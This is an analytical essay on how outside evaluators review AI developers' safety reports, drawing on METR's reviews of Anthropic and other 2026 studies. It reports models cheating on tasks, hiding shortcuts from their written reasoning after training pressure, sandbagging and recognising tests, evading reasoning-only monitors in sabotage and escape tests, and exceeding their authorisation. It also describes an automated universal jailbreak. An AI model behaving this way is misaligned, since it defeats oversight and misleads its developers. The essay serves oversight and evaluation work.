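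METR couldn't publish the answers, but it tried to check them by asking to interview employees who hadn't seen what their company had said. It had managed only one interview by the time it published the review, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

The checklist led Anthropic to discover an error in its own report. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic checks this text for bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model during training for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave a bad plan out of its written reasoning while still following it. Anthropic first told METR that its training had involved a negligible amount of this kind of pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader of the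 earlier draft could not have found this error, because Anthropic itself didn't know about it.

METR's main remaining disagreement with Anthropic was about what Opus 4 could do without writing anything down. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR largely accepted this, but thought the model might be able to hide simple thoughts, such as recognising a test. METR considered such hidden thoughts unlikely to create much risk, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

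The review also improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic wrote that the exercise had led it to substantially revise its account of the threats, and had supported changes in how it trained models to make their reasoning easier to monitor.

By March, Anthropic was answering more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) makes two major objections. The first is that Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognised them, or how that changed its behaviour. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from these tests. The second is that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities.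 That evidence was the same employee survey, which METR didn't think would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

In its own measurements of how long a task each model could complete, METR had also found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, Opus 4.5, though it warned that it hadn't searched for cheating in the same way both times. Cheating of this kind made METR doubt that Anthropic's tests had caught everything. As in May, it said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use without a major incident, in this case for weeks.

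After private correspondence with Anthropic, METR dropped three of its objections and downgraded a fourth from significant to minor. A reader with only the text would still have had all four. One of the dropped objections concerned a test of subtle sabotage. Anthropic had written that it hadn't managed to draw out the model's full ability in the test, so it had little confidence in the result, and it didn't publish the score. METR asked about the score, and dropped the objection when Anthropic confirmed that it was low.

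Private answers could also make METR more worried. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task when told to. Anthropic later told METR that the experiments had some methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability, but slightly more concerned that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

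Anthropic revised the report in early March, and METR removed two significant and six minor objections from the second version of its review. METR kept its two major disagreements and its criticism of the phrase "0 of 16".

### What the redactions hid

In the 2025 report, Anthropic redacted details of how it trained its models and filtered their data, how the models differed from one another, and the state of its internal research. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance, and that only two were material to its assessment. One covered an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The other covered the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1.

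Both were relevant because Anthropic argued partly from the models' similarity to their predecessors. On METR's advice, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with its reviewer. But METR couldn't directly verify the estimate of computing power, so it also had to trust the company on that point.

The March report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR would have described two of the five a little differently, and thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. But the redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions, and METR thought that publishing it wouldn't have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

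METR had no specific redactions to comment on in the section on automated research. The section still lacked the most important evidence, because Anthropic had summarised the survey's 16 varied answers in one sentence and hadn't included the form. SB 53's rule on describing redactions probably wouldn't have alerted anyone to the survey's problems, since a summary, unlike a blacked-out paragraph, doesn't show readers where something has been left out.

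### How far a reader can get

Readers can almost always check whether a report contains what it should. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers used only public evidence to assess whether a later Anthropic model could replace the rare expertise needed to create new chemical or biological weapons. They found that Anthropic had given outsiders an early version of the model to assess other dangers but hadn't disclosed any independent assessment of this one. The main weakness of such a check is that a company may have done something without mentioning it.

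A knowledgeable reader can also check most of an argument from the text alone. METR needed no private evidence for its objections about the early proxy and partial automation. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 similarly noticed that Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on a few experts, only three of whom had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. But Anthropic settled some of METR's questions in private, which shows that a reader who has only the text will sometimes object to a gap that the company could easily fill.

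Checking the evidence is much harder. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with people on a biological design task. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test might have understated the model's ability. This suspicion was sensible, but they had no way to test it and couldn't be certain without more information. They still agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold.

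Even METR got only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it did get the survey questions. From those summaries, it saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone to change their answer. The five employees might describe the conversations differently, and METR's review doesn't include their accounts.

A report's text can't show whether someone else's test would produce the same result. METR tested what the model could do instead of repeating Anthropic's survey. This was more useful because a second survey could have had the same problems as the first.

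These findings come from one reviewer's work with one company. METR decided which faults counted as significant, and other experts might rank them differently. It may also have missed some faults, as it missed the unanswered question in March. Anthropic could have vetoed the 2026 reviews, so a much more damaging review might never have appeared.

Anthropic was also unusually open. It published the first survey answers, gave METR the form and admitted that one answer was missing. If another company had published only "none of the participants", readers could not have known that five people had disagreed at first. Readers can therefore probably find a smaller share of the faults from the text when a company discloses less, although its report may also have more obvious gaps.

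Outside review isn't routine even at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has reviewed one of the company's risk reports. But for the August 2026 report, Anthropic published a review by its own model, Claude, which had access to internal messages, documents and code (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an external review but hadn't.

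## What a competent reader has to know

METR could criticise Anthropic's staff survey partly because it had run its own trials of how AI affects people's productivity. That experience wouldn't help much in checking a claim about nerve agents, and one safety report can contain both kinds of claim. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about twelve pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, seven on cyberattacks and fifteen on whether the model could manipulate people. It also covers safeguards, the automation of AI research, and loss of control over the model. Few people know both how to break into a company network and how to run an experiment on whether a chatbot changes someone's mind.

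### What a model cannot do

A rule-out claim usually depends on failed attempts, so an expert starts by asking how hard the developer tried. The result can depend heavily on the scaffolding around the model. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, September 2026) reports an extreme case. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffolding. It scored 99.9% with scaffolding that was designed for OpenAI's models and kept the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

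Both scores are correct. The standard setup is a fair way to compare different companies' models, but anyone who took 62.7% as the limit of this model's ability would badly underestimate it. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its advice to outside evaluators, and tells them to report a score only as a lower bound if it was still rising when the testing budget ran out. An expert therefore asks which tools the model had, how much text it could generate, whether it could retry after a mistake, and how the score changed as the budget grew. People mostly learn to ask these questions by running such tests themselves and watching a model fail for silly reasons.

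A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a missing file or a scoring rule that nobody told it about. Its score can also be too high because it saw the answers during training, which researchers call contamination, or because it found a way to cheat.

An expert considers whether each error makes a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Contamination and cheating make it look more dangerous, so a developer that overlooks them will tend to be too cautious. Crashed tools, refusals and small budgets make it look less dangerous, and these errors matter much more when a developer claims to have ruled out a dangerous capability.

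A score also needs a human baseline, meaning the results people get on the same task. The reader needs to know who those people were, how long they had, and whether the developer used their average or their best result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) recruited 24 experts for eight AI research tasks, with at least two on each, and compared models with the best expert attempt at each task. This demanding baseline suits a claim that a model has reached expert level. It is a poor baseline for a claim that a model is harmless, because a model that does worse than the best expert can still greatly help a beginner. To test for that danger, a developer would compare beginners who have the model with beginners who have only the internet.

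Tests also stop being useful when models get too good at them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Once a model reaches the top score, the test can't measure any further ability or rule it out. On a harder test, ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen old flaws in training, so it built another version of ExploitBench from flaws dating from June to August 2026.

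This kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every frontier model scored below 1%, including the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. By early September the benchmark was nearly solved. A reviewer who last looked at the field in the spring would still have thought the benchmark was a good test for ruling out advanced abilities.

The statistics are easier to learn. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of failing 20 times in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%:

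*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

If the true success rate were above about 14%, the developer would see 20 straight failures less than one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of that limit, which is 15% here.

A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. That leaves a 36% chance that it fails every time and the developer honestly reports that the model never succeeded.

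| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate compatible with this (95% limit) | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate would do this |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Less than 0.001% |

These figures hold only if the attempts are independent and the test resembles the real danger. Twenty attacks on one practice network are mostly evidence about that network. If it has a defence that this model cannot get past, the last nineteen attempts add almost no information, and the developer would have learned more from attacking ten networks twice each.

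A low success rate may also be enough to cause harm. OpenAI suggests that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $200 and works 5% of the time, an attacker will need twenty attempts on average and pay $4,000 for each break-in, which is cheap for a criminal gang. An official with no technical background could learn this arithmetic in an afternoon, but judging whether the attempts were independent requires understanding the test.

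### How a model behaves

Other claims are about what a model tends to do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

If a model never misbehaves in 50 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 clean trials, the limit falls to 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 incidents in a million similar tasks. Behavioural tests are also weakened by evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, because the model may then behave differently than it would in normal use.

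A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, or may deliberately do badly to hide an ability (called sandbagging). Even a thousand trials could show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and a developer sees no misbehaviour in 200 trials. If the model never suspected a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 1.5%. If it suspected a test in half of the trials, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to 3%. If it suspected one in 90% of the trials, only 20 are informative, and the limit rises to 14%.

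An expert therefore asks how often the model suspected a test, and whether it behaved differently when it did. The most obvious way to measure how often is to count remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, as Apollo Research did with GPT-5.5. This count is a minimum, because a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. The expert also asks how closely the test resembles real work. OpenAI based its test on a widely reported incident, and the training data of a later model might include those reports.

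Experts can disagree about what good behaviour in a test means. *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside commentary on the same model's system card, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment could be a warning sign. It also disputes OpenAI's confidence that the model can't hide messages in ordinary-looking text (steganography). To settle either disagreement, someone would have to design a test for which the two sides predict different results, rather than run more trials of the same kind.

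### How far to trust written reasoning

Much of the evidence about a model's behaviour comes from the reasoning it writes before it answers. Readers need to know whether this reasoning still reflects how the model reaches its answers, which depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

Training can spoil this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task properly. Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. During the run, the model openly discussed shortcuts less, and hacking-related terms fell by 61%.

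That figure alone would look like good news in a safety report, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also became 26% more common, according to a passage of Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If those signs are a good measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

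In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of training any model Google released, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

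A reader who had only the finished model's transcripts would have seen little talk of cheating. To discover the problem, the reader would have had to ask what the training rewarded and punished, and whether the system that gave out the rewards had access to the model's reasoning. Researchers who have trained models are the most likely to think to ask these questions. METR asked Anthropic a similar question in 2025, and the answer led Anthropic to correct its report.

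Written reasoning can become less informative without any such mistake. When OpenAI told its models to evade monitoring, it found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. OpenAI concludes in the system card that researchers need ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

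The trend continued with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI found can do harder tasks without visible reasoning than earlier models could (quoted in ptd 2026, *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*). In some tests of sabotage and of escape from restricted environments, the new models also evaded monitors that saw only their reasoning more often than earlier models had. They rarely evaded monitors that saw everything, including their actions. So if a safety report lists no findings from a monitor, the reader should check what the monitor could see.

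Sometimes the right test doesn't exist yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it hadn't been created. No reviewer could have found the result in Google's report, but one who follows the research might have asked whether anyone had tested for it.

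### Biology, chemistry and hacking

A general AI evaluator can tell whether a biology test ran properly, but may not know whether its questions are relevant to making a weapon. METR has acknowledged that it lacks expertise in some of the fields covered by Anthropic's argument about automated research. Other evaluators specialise in particular fields.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of what specialists can add. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model with different safeguards. Some had the full set that customers would get. One lacked the biological classifiers, which are separate filters around the model, so that the testers could see whether the model itself would refuse. Another had no biological safeguards.

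On most of SecureBio's tests, the model was about as capable as earlier ones, with some scores higher and others lower. More importantly, with the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening (such as the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders), although earlier models had refused them. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request.

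Customers would not have seen the problem, because every version with the full safeguards refused throughout. But one layer of protection had nearly disappeared, and anyone who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. Catching the problem took good timing and biologists who knew that evading screening deserved its own test. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later, which left OpenAI more than two weeks to act before the release on 17 November.

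A careful reviewer would then want to try new requests, because a developer that learns which requests a model failed to refuse can fix those and unintentionally miss similar ones. If the model refuses new requests written by another biologist, that's better evidence that the underlying weakness is gone.

Chemistry has the added difficulty that the same process can make a medicine or a poison. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from the company Scale AI and the US government's testing centre. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easy to recognise. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, so experts had to choose them and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge had to check them. Scale and the government keep the questions private so models can't learn the answers. The best models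 answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models in general about 50%.

Someone reading a claim about a model's chemistry ability needs to know what its test score means in a laboratory. A model might answer two thirds of the questions correctly and still get wrong the one step that would ruin the product, or it might know that step and miss questions about paperwork. A chemist can review the wrong answers and identify which ones would have stopped someone from making the product.

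For cyberattacks, the reader has to know which part of an attack a test covers. ExploitBench starts from a flaw that someone has already found. Finding a new flaw and moving through a defended network without setting off an alarm are separate tasks. A security specialist can judge how closely the practice target resembles a real company, as the staff of SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did for UK AISI. A high score on one part is weak evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack, but the model may still be dangerous because an attacker may be able to do the missing part by hand.

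### Safeguards, security and company decisions

When a developer admits that its model is dangerous, its argument for releasing the model depends on safeguards. Google's report distinguishes between the safeguards' coverage, which is whether they apply to the whole range of dangerous requests, and their robustness, which is whether they hold up when someone tries to get around them. Checking coverage requires subject specialists, since only they can list the dangerous requests, while checking robustness requires red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

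A good red-teamer builds software as well as writing prompts. When UK AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that applied the method automatically and kept it going through long conversations, even after the safeguards had blocked a request. A tester who typed prompts by hand might have counted each block as a success for the safeguards.

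OpenAI says such tests should match the attacker that the claim is about. A filter that stops amateurs may not stop a professional, so a developer that tests only against amateurs can support only a limited claim. Conversely, a team with months to work and an unlimited budget will break almost anything, and its success may be weak evidence of the threat from amateurs. The reader should ask how much skill, time and money the testers had, and whether a likely attacker would have more.

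Checking a developer's claims about information security takes another kind of specialist, because testing a model can't confirm that its weights are well protected. A security auditor would find out who can copy the weights, whether anyone would notice if they did, and whether staff follow the written rules when they're in a hurry. The auditor might also hire someone to try to steal the weights.

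Developers make claims about how their companies make decisions, such as that a committee reviewed the evidence or that staff can raise concerns freely. To check these claims, somebody has to read minutes and messages, interview the people involved, and compare their accounts. No test of the 737 MAX would have revealed that FAA managers had overruled specialists who objected to parts of the aircraft. Brundage and colleagues say the evidence auditors get should include governance records and staff interviews. They also think companies should have a formal chance to correct factual errors in an audit, without being able to influence its conclusions.

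Accident investigators, labour inspectors and financial auditors already have these interviewing skills, but they would need help to understand some of the answers. If an engineer says the team "didn't have time to elicit properly", an interviewer who doesn't know what "elicit" means in this context may move on to the next question.

Someone also has to judge whether the steps of the argument, taken together, support its conclusion. Safety engineers have developed methods for this in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Barrett (2026) describes an outside review that applied one of them, Assurance 2.0, to Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its developers. Reviewers using this method state the justification for each step and then look for "defeaters", reasons the step could be wrong. METR objected that Anthropic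 never argued for its "early proxy", and this method is good at finding that kind of fault.

### Who should be on the team

A team that can check a whole safety report needs at least the people in this table.

| Claim | Reviewer | What the reviewer has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks an ability | Engineer who has built similar tests and knows statistics | Transcripts, budgets and discarded runs |
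| The model behaves well | Researcher who has trained models | Written reasoning and what the training rewarded |
| It can't help make a biological or chemical weapon | A biologist and a chemist | Full questions and answers, and a model that doesn't refuse |
| It can't carry out a serious cyberattack, or the safeguards would stop one | Red-teamer with a background in hacking | The model with and without its safeguards |
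| Nobody can steal the model | Security auditor | Access records, staff permissions and buildings |
| The company followed its own rules | Investigator used to interviewing | Minutes, messages and staff |
| The conclusion follows from all this | Lead reviewer trained in safety arguments | Everything the others found |

That makes eight people, or nine with a behavioural scientist to assess claims about manipulation. Not all of them need to work full-time on every report. The test engineer, the training researcher and the lead reviewer are the core, since elicitation, evaluation awareness and bad arguments can affect nearly any claim. The others could work for several reviewing bodies and join when a report needs them, so a small state office could reasonably start with just the core.

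Brundage and colleagues expect that many auditing organisations won't have all the necessary expertise, and suggest that they subcontract or form consortia. DualChem came out of a similar arrangement between Scale and the government, which chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company knew how to build tests, while the government had expertise across different kinds of risk and could bring people together.

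When specialists divide the work, each can miss a fault that the other would have caught. A biologist might see a score of zero and conclude that the model knows nothing about a pathogen, when the test engineer would have noticed that it had refused to answer. The engineer might not realise that the questions were too easy to be informative. The specialists should therefore read some of the same transcripts and discuss them.

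Some evidence suggests that such discussion helps. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score proposals for safety research from one to five. Four researchers first scored each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53% before the discussions, and 68% among the revised scores they were strongly confident in.

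People who agree can both be wrong, and people who talk to each other may simply copy each other. Baig and colleagues addressed the second problem by comparing each researcher's judgments with those of the other pair, who had talked separately. Some of the disagreements were about how well a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Misreadings are easy to correct, but a lone reviewer of a 200-page system card is quite likely to make one. A contested claim should therefore probably have at least two readers, which makes the full team larger than the table suggests.

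### Whether an AI could do the reading

AI models can read a 200-page system card in minutes, and some already have more knowledge of biology than most evaluators. If they could assess safety reports well, a small office could do the work of a large one.

Baig and colleagues tested how well models judge research. They limited the test to 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and other leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

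With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability doesn't seem to guarantee good judgment on this task.

The comparison may be unfair to both sides. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 used very few tokens and apparently couldn't search the web. The models also couldn't discuss the proposals, which had helped the humans. The study therefore gives a lower bound on what models can do.

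The larger limitation is that the models were judging research proposals, not safety reports. Nobody knows for certain which of two proposals would turn out better, so Baig and colleagues used researchers' preferences as the right answer. Many questions about a safety report have firmer answers, such as whether the developer gave a human baseline or whether six of the twenty runs crashed. A model could be bad at predicting researchers' preferences and still be good at finding crashed runs.

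Sherburn's results are much more favourable to AI. In TasteVal, a model designs experiments for an AI research problem, a separate AI system writes the code and runs them, and the model decides what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human attempts to reach the same result (an estimated 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37). Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. This suggests that models could already help with the fourth check by designing new tests of a developer's claim.

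The two studies are compatible because in TasteVal the model gets results back from its experiments and can correct a bad idea, whereas in TASTE it has to judge an idea from the text. Reading a safety report without access to the model or its transcripts is more like TASTE. Checking the evidence with full access falls between the two, which is another reason to give reviewers that access.

Models are still unreliable at some work that a reviewing office would want to give them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The DualChem results also suggest caution about letting models decide which answers are dangerous. The models' risk ratings for chemistry questions differed significantly from the experts', and the models usually answered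 even the questions they had marked as having harmful uses.

It also matters whose model reads the report. Anthropic had Claude, its own model, review its August risk report. Claude might share the blind spots of the models it was assessing, and a model that had learned to hide something would be a poor choice to look for it. A reviewer could use a rival company's model, or several, and compare their answers. This would help with favouritism but less with mistakes that all the models tend to make.

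A direct test would be to take real safety reports, add faults that experts have agreed on, and count how many a model finds and how many false alarms it raises. METR's objections to Anthropic's reports would be a good starting point, but newer models may have been trained on METR's reviews. Until someone runs such a test properly, reviewers should use AI mainly for jobs where a person can check the result.

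Suppose a developer hands over 10,000 transcripts and a model flags 200 as faulty. People can read all 200, and then a random 300 of the 9,800 that the model passed. If they find no faults in those 300, the arithmetic for failed attempts gives a 95% upper limit of 1% on the fault rate among the passed transcripts, so the model has probably missed fewer than 100. Whether that's good enough depends on the developer's claim. If the claim is that a system cannot do something, a single missed success can be enough to refute it.

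## Whether evaluators that depend on companies can be independent

Even a review team with all the right specialists needs money for salaries, access to the transcripts and permission to publish its findings. If the company under review provides any of these, it can influence the result without asking for a favorable one.

Evaluators' most familiar dependence on companies is financial, and it includes free use of costly AI models as well as fees. Access matters at least as much, because a company that takes offence may not give the evaluator access again. Some companies also have a contractual right to cut parts of an evaluator's report or block it. People who can test frontier models have also often worked at an AI company, or would like to, and many of them know each other.

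An evaluator can avoid one of these ties and still have another. METR, for instance, doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it needs their permission to study their unreleased models.

### METR's study of four companies

The most ambitious outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.

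METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. This report covered the companies' use of AI over a month rather than the launch of a particular model, so it could include models that no system card had described yet.

METR grouped its evidence under means, motive and opportunity: what the agents could do, whether they might try it, and whether the safeguards would let them succeed. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against a company's efforts to find and shut it down. It expected them to become substantially better at this in the coming months. The four companies had no right to block this conclusion, which none of them would have enjoyed publishing.

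METR also acknowledged that a company could leave the study unannounced at any time before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies stayed until the end, but they can't tell whether a fifth started and left. If companies with worrying results are more likely to leave, a study like this one will make the industry look safer than it is.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The redactions removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report doesn't show where.

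METR also left out some unflattering claims. It says these were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and that its need for good relations with companies affected judgment calls like this. Any careful writer would drop such claims, so readers may have lost little. Readers can't check whether METR kept flattering claims that were just as weak, which would matter more. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is a bigger loss for a regulator or customer who wants to know which company is the least careful.

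A reader commenting on METR's summary argues that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That's probably true of any single company. But companies also benefit from METR's evaluations, because a favourable review from an organisation known for honesty is much more credible than their own assurances.

### Who can stop a report

METR sent the four companies a draft of the *Frontier Risk Report* a week before publication and made only minor changes in response. Anthropic had far more control over METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

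In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made small changes to the wording and method but didn't change its conclusions.

Anthropic's restraint in using its veto offers limited reassurance, because a veto can affect even a review that the company never blocks. Reviewers who have spent weeks on a document have a reason to soften any paragraph they know could stop its publication.

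Two weeks later, METR published two more documents under better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

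Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have interpreted it differently from METR if they had seen it.

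METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the companion document covering the August report, shows that METR will publish conclusions a company may not like. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can't easily tell whether evaluators investigated well if they publish only an overall judgment. A company could then get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator. If evaluators also publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge the evaluators.

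By that standard, the November assessment was a step backwards in one respect, even though METR had more access and freedom. The public couldn't see the evidence and had to trust METR's reading of it. METR's independence therefore matters more than it would for a report that anyone could check.

### What testers' contracts allow

METR's strong reputation helps it bargain, and other testers may get worse terms. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies disclosed about outside tests of the models they were selling in autumn 2025. It relied partly on the companies' own survey answers and found no such disclosures from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The table shows the other five.

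| Company | Fullest access to a model | Longest continuous access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early versions | Not stated | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks | Free for tests of the released model, otherwise needs approval |
| Google DeepMind | Safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Company staff write up the results |
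| xAI | Version without safety training or filters | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Version without safety training or filters | Not stated | Free once the model is out |

Under OpenAI's terms, evaluators could test the public version of a model and publish their findings without approval. If they tested the model before it was public, when their findings could still have delayed the release, they worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval to publish. OpenAI also wrote its own summaries of their findings. Evaluators could check these for factual errors, but OpenAI decided what appeared in the system card. A system card's description of external testing may therefore be accurate and still leave out what the tester considered most important.

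Google DeepMind controlled even more of the process. Outside testers chose their own methods, but they gave their analyses and raw data to company staff, who rated how harmful the results were and wrote the reports. The company paid the testers but didn't name them, so a reader who suspected that Google had played down a result couldn't have asked them about it.

xAI's answers look generous, but it didn't name its evaluators either. Charnock and colleagues found no case of a company giving outsiders more than 20 working days, and five weeks would be 25. Either xAI gave somebody an unusual amount of time that Charnock and colleagues didn't know about, or its answer means something different. Without a name, nobody outside can find out.

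Contracts also cover what happens to the test questions. If a company records them, it could train its next model to pass, or learn what the evaluators are looking for. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai described arrangements under which they don't keep the testers' prompts and answers. OpenAI offered this on request when it was technically feasible. The EU's Code of Practice forbids signatories from undermining a test by storing or analysing this material without the evaluators' permission.

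### Access that a company can withdraw

Anthropic has since gone further than any of these terms. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. The team's six members have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), on the French technology site Clubic, reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can still require some redactions.

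A team inside the company is more likely to notice what a report leaves out, because it can question the people who ran the tests. METR had already found problems with only a small amount of access. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and discovered several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with someone from the research group Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses, according to METR's list of publications.

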